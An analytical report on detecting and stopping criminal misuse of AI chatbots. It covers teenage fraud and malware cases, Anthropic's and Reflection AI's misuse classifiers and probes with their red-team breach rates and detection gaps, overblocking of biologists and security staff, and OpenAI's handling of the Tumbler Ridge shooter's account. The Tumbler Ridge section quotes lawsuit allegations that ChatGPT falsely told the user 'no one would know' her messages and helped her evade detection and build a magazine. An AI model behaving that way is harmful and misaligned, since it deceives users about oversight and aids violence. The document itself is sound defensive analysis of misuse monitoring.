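| Age of suspects | 14, 15 and 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Earlier record | None known | Arrest a month earlier over credit-card fraud | None known |
| Damage | At least 2,500 contracts sold | About 7.25 million membership records taken | 46,812 accounts cancelled |
| What the AI probably added | Speed | Help with writing the program | Speed |

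It is unclear whether ChatGPT refused or flagged anything in these three cases. Requests to speed up a program or rewrite it in another language are ordinary. To recognize the misuse, a reviewer would have had to notice that the program cancelled other people's subscriptions or tried thousands of strangers' passwords, and the boys may never have shown ChatGPT that part.

The victims were better placed to notice. Bandai's company saw the attacks and blocked the boy, but he continued by changing his internet address about 30 times, according to Automaton. The company went to the police the same month, and the police identified him from communication records. They arrested him about seven months after the attack.

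### Anthropic's novice malware author

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes someone with limited formal coding skills who used Claude to build malware and tools for doxing (exposing a person's private details). Of the seven cases, this is the only other one that clearly involves a novice, and the only one in which the AI company appears to have found the person before the police or a victim did.

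The person started with simple scripts and a basic doxing toolkit, probably made by somebody else. With Claude's help, the person added facial recognition to the toolkit and made it able to search the dark web, the part of the internet reached through software that hides users' identities. The person also turned a crude generator of malicious scripts into a program with a graphical interface, whose output was meant to evade security software and keep control of infected computers.

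Anthropic found the activity with its classifiers and its tools for summarising large numbers of conversations, and banned the account. It had not confirmed that anyone had used the malware. The post doesn't say whether the person had an earlier record or whether Claude refused any requests, but the account clearly got a lot of help before the ban. Anthropic judged that the resulting tools were beyond the person's own skill, but did not report testing whether they worked as intended, so the AI may have added less danger than the list of features suggests.

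Anthropic would have learned almost nothing from a first request for a simple script, and facial recognition is a common student project. The combination of requests became more revealing as the work progressed, because few innocent people need to identify strangers, take control of computers remotely and also hide from security software. The main exceptions are professionals who test a company's defences with its permission, and they are a serious source of false alarms in tests of cyber monitors.

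### Why hackers leave a longer trail

Livelsberger's reported questions to ChatGPT took an hour. The rest of his preparation was buying guns, collecting a truck and driving to Nevada, none of which ChatGPT could record. Hackers, by contrast, do much of their work in text, and a novice does a good part of it inside the chat. Someone who can't program has to paste in an error message, ask why the code fails, run it again and return with the next error. Even a person who opened an account that morning can therefore build up a pattern of misuse during a first offence.

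The Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI banned left a trail of this sort, which OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) treats as a sign of "ongoing development rather than occasional testing". That developer was an experienced criminal, whereas beginners usually need more help with debugging, so their trails should be longer and probably less disguised.

This advantage has limits. Skilled teenagers who want one slow program sped up leave almost no trail. Hayashi used several AI services, so each provider would have seen only part of his work. Better models also need fewer attempts to produce working code, so a novice who would once have spent a week fixing errors now leaves a shorter trail. But people increasingly let AI agents run and test the code, in which case the provider's logs can show what the code did as well as what the user asked for.

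A long series of debugging requests gives the provider more chances to see what the code is for. It isn't suspicious in itself, since millions of programmers debug code every day.

With hacking, a provider can often wait for that evidence. Bandai Channel was down for more than a month, but the company repaired its systems and refunded its customers. The harm from stolen personal data is harder to repair, but waiting another day to ban a suspicious programmer will rarely lead to a death. Before a bombing, the provider may see only an hour of questions and have to decide from those alone whether to tell someone.

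Refusals also work better against some of these people than others. Hayashi would probably have written no ransomware if every service he tried had turned him down. A refusal would hardly have slowed Bartkus, who had a partner, a stock of chemicals and years of practice. A provider may be able to stop a novice hacker from doing harm without identifying him, but somebody has to find a capable bomber in order to stop him.

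### The chats that never came to light

These cases became public because of an attack, an arrest or a company's decision to publish, and partly by chance. Bartkus asked his questions in January, and the public learned of them in June from the complaint against Park. If Bartkus had worked alone, there would have been no accomplice to charge, and the chats might never have become public. Hayashi's program became known only because police were investigating him for something else.

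Databases of AI incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database's entry *AI Chatbot Allegedly Used to Research Explosive Materials* is based on three reports, all published after Park's arrest. It describes both men as using the chatbot, whereas the prosecutors' summary mentions only Bartkus using it. The database also lists a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, as a similar case. Such a collection can show that attackers sometimes consult chatbots, but it has no entries for people who asked the same questions and then did nothing.

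Whether the police should look into everyone who asks a chatbot a mix of questions like Livelsberger's depends heavily on how many people do so. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Suppose that over a year one in 100,000 of them asked such a mix, and that ten of those people were planning an attack. Only one in 800 of the 8,000 people who asked would be dangerous, and sending the police to all of them would be very hard to defend. If one in 10 million asked, and ten were still planning an attack, one in eight of the 80 people would be dangerous, and many people would want the police to look into all 80. The public record of the Las Vegas case doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

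These cases also make safeguards look weaker than they are, because someone who gave up after a chatbot refused to help never appears in a police file.

The attackers also used models from 2023 to 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so a beginner could probably get more help now than the modest amount most of them got. By August 2025 Anthropic was warning that people with little technical knowledge could run complex attacks with AI, according to Trend Micro's *Anthropicの脅威インテリジェンスレポートを読み解く* (2025). Japan's National Police Agency, in *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), described crimes that abuse generative AI and other advanced technology as frequent.

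OpenAI could find part of the missing information by counting how many other accounts asked about quantities of explosives, ways to set them off and untraceable guns within a single hour, for example during the month before the Las Vegas explosion. Software could do this without any employee reading the conversations. Finding out how many of those people meant harm would be much harder and would intrude on those who didn't.

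## Classifiers for biological and hacking requests

A provider that refuses dangerous requests from everyone doesn't need to know which users mean harm. This approach works particularly well against novices, because they tend to ask openly and can't do much without the answer.

The approach works best where the information itself is dangerous, as with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. It would do little to prevent a shooting, which takes hardly any specialist knowledge.

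### How the filters work

A text classifier is a second, usually smaller, language model that reads a conversation and scores how harmful it is. Anthropic trains its own on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Some classifiers read only the user's question, and others read only the model's answer. An exchange classifier reads both, because an answer can look harmless without the question.

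A probe reads the model's internal activations instead of the text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token they compute thousands of numbers called activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

Harm score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The main model already computes the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

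A conversation monitor scores the whole conversation after each new message to detect when the steps so far add up to something harmful. It needs only the current conversation, so it also works on new users.

### Anthropic's filters for weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first filters of this kind. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

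The newer system works in two stages. A probe checks every exchange, and a text classifier also checks those the probe scores high enough. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

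As with human review, a second check helps most when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers, and that the first combination stopped more attacks.

They also paid red-teamers to attack each version. A breach counted as serious if a single method got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

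| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Queries refused on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Refusals fell by less than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.38% figure, from 2025, is also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% figure is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries.

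The figure of 5.1 breaches per million comes from one breach in about 198,000 attempts. If the newest system were as easy to breach as the one in the row above, the red-teamers would still have found at most one breach about half the time. If it were as weak as the older design, that would have happened about one time in nine. The newest system is probably stronger than the older design, but the test can't show by how much.

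These red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the newest system. A novice who asks a plain question should be much easier to stop, so the results are more reassuring about novices than about experts. The system's sensitivity on real traffic is unknown, but its false-positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, since that figure also counts any real misuse the system flagged.

### A probe for hacking requests

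Hacking is harder to filter because security staff routinely test their own systems with the same techniques criminals use on other people's. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe carries a memory from token to token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token.

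The researchers divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label the chunks as harmful or harmless. They trained the probe on more than a million chunks and tested it on 6,282 other conversations, mostly long ones in which an AI agent used software tools. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations. A text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks.

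The comparison gives the probe an advantage because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3, a general-purpose model, received a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The researchers also excluded chunks that the labelling model couldn't decide how to label, which would probably be the hardest for a real filter to classify.

A second test is more relevant to one-off misuse because it used single requests, 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% but flagged only one harmless request. Those results give likelihood ratios of about 34 for the probe and 430 for Kimi K3, although the second figure would halve if Kimi K3 had flagged one more harmless request. A provider that wants to stop a novice's single harmful request with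 few false alarms might therefore do better with a text monitor such as Kimi K3, or with a probe that passes suspicious requests to one.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. If everything the probe flagged counts as blocked, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, so a determined one would probably succeed more often.

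The probe's false alarm rate depended heavily on what users were doing. It flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%), about a tenth of its rate on the harmless test conversations, which were deliberately challenging. A provider that measures errors only on general traffic can therefore report a low rate while its filter blocks security professionals far more often.

### When a conversation turns harmful

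Some harmful requests are split into steps that each look harmless. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how well monitors detect these requests. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. The part of the benchmark on split requests is relevant to misuse by the user, while another part covers innocent users whose agent obeys instructions hidden in an email or other tool output.

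The researchers marked a window in each harmful transcript. The window starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the user's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

The table shows results for three monitors on split requests, each allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

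| What the monitor sees | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Monitoring the whole conversation raised the share of harmful transcripts caught from 78% to 94%, but even the best monitor placed its first flag correctly only half the time. The researchers also chose the thresholds after seeing the results. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the figures in the last column fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

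Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. An early flag still stops the harm, but Pramod and colleagues found that many of these flags fell on preparatory steps that caused no harm directly. Many harmless users take the same steps, and in real traffic they would far outnumber the misusers. An early flag also gives a human reviewer less evidence.

Most monitor models flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. The benchmark counts these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider that wanted to identify dangerous users might not consider them errors, since the user did make the request.

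One language model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, so these transcripts may be easier to classify than real ones, as was the case with synthetic employee records. A 10% false-positive limit is also far too high for a large provider, which could not interrupt a tenth of its legitimate conversations.

### What the error rates mean in people

Suppose a filter checks one legitimate conversation a week from each of 100 million people. The last column shows what would happen if each person had 20 such conversations and the filter's errors were independent.

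| False-positive rate | People wrongly blocked, one conversation each | People wrongly blocked at least once, 20 conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 million | about 64 million |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | about 2 million |

Real errors are correlated. A filter that wrongly blocks one question about viruses will probably wrongly block the next, so fewer people would be blocked than the last column suggests, but some of them would be blocked every day.

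Now suppose that another 1,000 people seek help with an attack that week and the filter stops 950 of them. If each person has one conversation, the filter would stop about 5,300 legitimate users for every attacker it stops at the 5% rate, and about 105 at the 0.1% rate. Refusing 105 harmless questions to stop one attacker seems justified, but refusing 5,300 is harder to defend unless the attack could kill a very large number of people.

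### Who gets blocked

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked queries went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still got help. At the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, estimates the rate of these fallbacks at 5% and argues that Anthropic should work towards 1% and then 0.1%. It also points out that without the strict filter, users would have had the weaker model all the time. That is a good defence of the launch for users as a whole, but the launch did little for a biologist, who would have been sent to the weaker model for nearly every work question.

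A rate of 5% is 100 times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on an earlier model. The comparison is loose, because Fable 5's filters also covered hacking and the development of frontier AI models. But much of the increase came from Anthropic's decision to add what it calls a safety margin, blocking content that was very likely harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous content. A company can therefore get a low false-positive rate by blocking fewer topics as well as by building better classifiers.

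In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people who ask about symptoms and lab results or study biology in class. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. These are ordinary subjects in drug research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

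Security staff had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new hacking filters intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool than the previous ones did, partly because they now let users search for software vulnerabilities. The filters still redirect requests for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, and requests to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that these filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

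Students lose less each time the filter wrongly blocks them, because a weaker model can usually answer a textbook question. But they are the hardest group to tell apart from the people the filter is meant to stop. A first-year microbiology student and a novice who wants to grow a pathogen may ask the same basic questions, and neither has a job that would explain why they are asking.

### Verified access

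One remedy is to give professionals a looser filter once they prove who they are. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) announced three tiers of access for vetted security teams, who apply for the one that suits their work. Everyone else gets models with safeguards that "block most cyber work". A similar programme for life scientists, which Anthropic developed with the US government, enrolled its first participants in summer 2026. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

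Applicants give up some privacy in return. Security teams must convince Anthropic that they are professionals and that their work needs the tier they want, so the company learns who they are and roughly what they do. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate discounted plan that requires a verified principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group, at an academic or nonprofit institution. The investigator can then add others in the lab. If the access programmes worked the same way, a doctoral student could get access through a supervisor, but an amateur or a school pupil could not.

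Verification gives the provider some of what an employer already knows about its staff, but it won't stop an insider, who has a real job and would pass the check. Anthropic describes another arrangement that lets business customers keep more of their privacy, in which they store the monitoring data on their own systems and, by default, do any human review themselves.

Once professionals can get access separately, the general filter can be stricter while hindering science and security work less. The filter still applies to students, hobbyists, professionals who can't or won't enrol, and the occasional would-be attacker. A clean record doesn't exempt any of them, because exemption requires credentials.

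### How much a novice gains from a model

The value of this blocking depends partly on how much a model would help a novice without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

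The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
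| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). The people with AI also grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped them start and make progress but seldom helped them finish.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

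The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The laboratory was fully equipped, participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, and about half were studying biological sciences or related fields. But the trial may have understated what AI can do, since participants had only four hours of training in using the models and couldn't study outside the sessions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

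Filters on those models would probably have prevented little if they had been on, because the models gave little decisive help. That may not be true of later models. In 2025 the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. By August 2026, Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere.

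Anthropic's warning isn't specifically about beginners. The company's tests of Mythos 5.1 included a tabletop exercise in which biologists with doctoral-level training worked with AI experts. Such an exercise can show that a model gives expert advice, but not whether a beginner could keep the cells alive. The experts and forecasters surveyed before the 2025 trial expected 27% of the people with AI to finish, about five times the share who did. Repeating the trial with current models would provide better evidence than another forecast.

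The trial is much less reassuring about hacking, where a model can do most of the work and the user needs no manual skill. Alfano and colleagues write that capable models led to a general increase in cyberattacks in October 2026. A novice hacker can also test code immediately, whereas the people in the trial waited days to learn whether their cells had survived.

### Holding back new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that whether people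 can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

Anthropic had made a different choice with Fable 5, releasing it behind a very broad filter and narrowing the filter afterwards, reasoning that waiting would have delayed the benefits by weeks or months. A broad filter protects against misuse only if it reliably stops dangerous requests, however many harmless ones it also blocks. If Anthropic feared that its classifiers would miss too many dangerous requests, a wider safety margin might not have been enough. If the classifiers instead blocked too many harmless requests, the company could have released the models anyway and apologised to biologists, as it had before. The quoted passage doesn't specify which problem the company found, but a decision to give up revenue is stronger evidence of a real weakness than a general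 warning.

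## The Tumbler Ridge account that was banned but not reported

A provider that refuses a dangerous request still has to decide whether to tell the police about the person who made it. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada, but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. She also wounded 27 people.

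OpenAI's software correctly flagged the first account and its staff read the conversations, so the June decision was about how to respond.

### From the ban to the attack

OpenAI described how it had handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

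OpenAI staff debated alerting the police and decided against it, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). People suing OpenAI allege that its Intelligence and Investigations Team, which specialises in threat assessment and counterterrorism, urged the company to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has tested these claims.

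| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she thought about a mass attack | Lawsuits, quoting the chats |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flagged the account, staff reviewed it and OpenAI banned it | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Staff debated telling the police | The Wall Street Journal |
| June 2025 | Investigators recommended a referral and OpenAI twice said no | Lawsuits |
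| After the ban | She used a second account | OpenAI |
| 10 February 2026 | She killed eight people | Police |
| After her name became public | OpenAI found the second account and gave it to the police | OpenAI |

OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered the shooter's new account only after her name was public. The plaintiffs allege that she told ChatGPT on that account that OpenAI had deactivated her old one for violent content. If so, OpenAI could have looked for her by searching for users who mention such a ban, without comparing email addresses or network traffic. Most of the people it found would be harmless, and some would be complaining about a mistake. But checking whether someone is evading a ban intrudes on them much less than a visit from the police.

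### Why the account fell short

At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI later relaxed its criteria because users may not discuss a target, means and time, which implies that reviewers had been looking for these.

By that standard, the decision may well have been correct. The attack came eight months later, and nothing made public so far shows that Van Rootselaar had chosen a date by June. OpenAI's reviewers could have applied the threshold properly and still not reported her, because the threshold itself was bad.

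Requiring evidence that an attack is imminent helps to separate the few people who will act from those who have violent fantasies for years and never act on them. But the FBI's study of active shooters found that attackers often plan for a week or longer. A company that waits for imminence will alert no one during the months when a doctor or a parent has the best chance of helping, and the user may stop talking to the chatbot before the danger becomes imminent.

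It is harder to say whether the reviewers were right about credibility, because that depends on what they had in front of them.

### What the chats show

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to keep the chats sealed. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled that they had not shown compelling reasons to do so, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed the parties to black out references to third parties and guidance on making weapons. The plaintiffs publicly filed their complaints, with long quotations from the chats, on 8 December, but the complete logs are still not public. Because the plaintiffs chose them, the quotations probably show ChatGPT at its worst.

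*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in spring 2025 Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she thought about "a mass casualty attack". When ChatGPT replied that many people have violent thoughts without intending to act on them, she answered that she enjoyed hers and sometimes thought about "actually doing bad things". These messages came before the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers could have read them if they were on the first account. They express a disturbing wish but contain no plan.

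Other exchanges are much closer to a plan. According to Johnson, she told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms and liked playing with explosives. She asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, a large shopping centre in neighbouring Alberta, and later wrote that she was going to do it. She also discussed a high-rise in Calgary as a target.

The press reports do not date these exchanges, and their dates are the most important unknown about the June decision. If she wrote about the mall before the ban, the reviewers had a target, a means and a stated intention, and it is hard to see how they could have judged that the risk was not credible. If she wrote about it afterwards, the June decision is much easier to defend, and OpenAI's worse failure was not recognising her when she came back.

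Some of the chats clearly came after the ban. About six months before the attack, she asked whether people would idolise her as a mass shooter. ChatGPT's last message to her, on the day of the attack, answered a question about the timing of school shootings. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT gave her advice on avoiding detection after she mentioned her deactivated account, and that it helped her with a 3D-printed ammunition magazine that she is believed to have used. O'Leary's letter mentions no flag on the second account before the attack. A classifier that flagged her once should have had a good chance of flagging her again, so OpenAI needs to explain whether its software missed these conversations or flagged them and nobody acted.

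ChatGPT also misled her about who might read her messages. When she talked about attacking the mall, it said it would not call the police, and then told her "you could tell me anything and no one would know". OpenAI scans conversations with software, and its staff read some of them. An assurance like this might make a user reveal more, which would help detection, but it also removes any deterrent effect of monitoring.

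In another reply, ChatGPT told her that she was no longer just thinking about violence and was arming herself. A classifier that reads the model's answers as well as the user's questions might have flagged this reply. But the reply is weaker evidence than it looks, because chatbots often go along with a user's dramatic claims, and ChatGPT may have written something similar to people who were only making up a story.

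### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to EconoTimes, its motion to dismiss the lawsuits cites more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 messages urging her to seek professional help. The motion also cites more than 10,000 messages with no reference to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School or any of the plaintiffs.

The refusals partly defend ChatGPT's behaviour, but they also raise doubts about OpenAI's monitoring. Very few harmless users can have received 1,800 refusals, and software can count refusals without anybody reading a conversation. It is unclear how much a count would have helped in June, because the published figures don't separate the two accounts or show how many refusals concerned violence. A user who keeps requesting forbidden sexual content could also reach a high total. Still, a refusal count is a simple record of a user's pattern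 of behaviour, and OpenAI apparently had one.

OpenAI also disputes the allegation that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says that after the newer model gave several safety responses, Van Rootselaar complained about the update and wrote that she would switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

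This suggests the newer model was less likely to go along with her, which is to OpenAI's credit. But sending fewer messages to ChatGPT did not make her less dangerous, and she was still using it on the day of the attack. If she did switch, the other company would not have known her history unless OpenAI had shared its record of her.

### What other people knew

Van Rootselaar was already a repeat misuser when OpenAI banned her. The plaintiffs allege that she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for more than a year before the attack, which would mean she began at least four months before the ban. Her second account looked like a newcomer's only because OpenAI had failed to connect it to the first.

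The RCMP said after the attack that officers had gone to the family's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had sometimes taken her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. About two years before the attack, they had also seized guns from the home, which they later returned to their lawful owner. Police, health workers and her family therefore all knew that she had been in serious distress.

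One person may have known about the attack beforehand. US prosecutors have charged Melody Bryant, of Washington state, with conspiring to murder people in a foreign country. They allege that Bryant was in daily contact with Van Rootselaar for months, sent her money, agreed to distribute a livestream of the attack and did not report the plan (Johnson, 2026, *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting is ordered detained*). A grand jury indicted Bryant in October 2026 (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant*, which uses Bryant's legal name). Bryant had entered no plea by the detention hearing that month.

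If the allegations are true, this was very specific leakage, and Van Rootselaar, like many earlier attackers, confided in someone she took for an ally. Prosecutors say she told Bryant she had killed her mother and brother before she went to the school.

OpenAI had her own description of what she enjoyed and wanted to do, which the authorities lacked. She had also told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the company had a good idea of where to send a warning. The town is so small that the local police would probably have recognised her.

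A referral is more useful when the police can combine it with facts of their own. Suppose that chats like hers are 1,000 times as common among future attackers as among other people. If nobody knows anything else about a user, such chats might raise the estimated chance of an attack from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. If the police already put the chance at one in 10,000 because of the guns and their earlier visits, the same chats would raise it to about one in 11. These numbers are invented, and they somewhat overstate the gain because the chats and the police visits may both reflect the same distress. But a company that judges a conversation on its own can still underestimate how useful it would be to someone who knows more about the user.

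This argument is much weaker for someone with no record anywhere, since the police would have little to add. A referral of Van Rootselaar would have been unusually useful because officers had already met her several times, but it still might not have stopped her. In the eight months before the attack, they could have visited once more, found no plan and left, or they could have asked who in the house had guns or persuaded a doctor to see her again.

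### What OpenAI changed

O’Leary promised Solomon several changes:

- a direct point of contact with Canadian police
- further work with the Canadian government on the criteria for referrals
- better detection of banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous
- periodic checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect possible violence
- replies that direct users in distress to help in their own area.

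OpenAI had already made the most important change, which was to make its referral criteria more flexible. O’Leary wrote that the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", and that reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed a target, a means and a time, if there might still be a risk of imminent violence. Under the new rules, O’Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

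If the looser criteria took effect before February, OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old ones. Its staff had already read those accounts, which were far fewer than its users. In the letter, O'Leary wrote only that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today", and described no review of old cases. A company that lowers its threshold after deciding that the old one was too high has a good reason to review the most serious accounts it decided not to report.

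Dropping the requirement for a target, a means and a time catches more real planners, but also more people who are only talking. Suppose someone planning an attack has a 50% chance of mentioning each of these to a chatbot, and a harmless user who talks about violence has a 10% chance.

| A referral requires | Planners caught | Harmless users caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | 0.1% | 125 |
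| At least two | 50% | 2.8% | 18 |
| At least one | 87.5% | 27.1% | 3 |

The calculation assumes that people mention each of the three details independently. In practice, someone who names a target is probably more likely to discuss weapons, so the differences between the rows would be smaller. But the strictest rule would still miss many planners, and the loosest would give reviewers very little information. OpenAI's new rule relies on reviewers' judgement instead of a fixed number of details. That seems sensible, since a reviewer can consider how long someone has talked about violence and whether they have guns, but it makes the threshold hard for outsiders to check.

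### How many similar accounts there are

The downside of a lower reporting threshold depends on how many other users wrote similar things and hurt no one. This is easy to overlook after an attack, when it seems obvious that OpenAI should have reported the account.

OpenAI has not published that number, and O'Leary's letter contains no counts. The missing figures include how many accounts the software flagged for violence in June 2025, how many of those a person reviewed, how many OpenAI banned and how many it referred. How many of the banned users later hurt someone is also unknown.

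The nearest substitute is OpenAI's total number of referrals, which was just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 800 a year. If OpenAI applies its new criteria as O'Leary described them, accounts at least as worrying as this one should be among those 800. Suppose that one of the 800 would otherwise commit a mass killing. To stop it, the police would also look into 799 other people. At ten hours each, that would take about 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four or five officers worldwide. Many people would consider that worthwhile to save eight lives, if the visits worked.

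The estimate could be far too low. OpenAI's reviewers may refer only a small fraction of the accounts that look like this one, picking them out by details they would have missed in June 2025. If there were 50 similar accounts for every one they refer, a threshold that reliably caught all of them would send the police 40,000 cases a year, which would take more than 200 officers to handle. But some of the 800 would have met the old threshold, so the new one may add fewer than 800 cases.

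Mistaken referrals also reduce the privacy of the people reported. According to Judge Corley, Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with mental health problems, and some of the disputed chats are about violent sexual fantasies. A report on a harmless teenager could give equally private messages to the local police, who in a small town may know the family.

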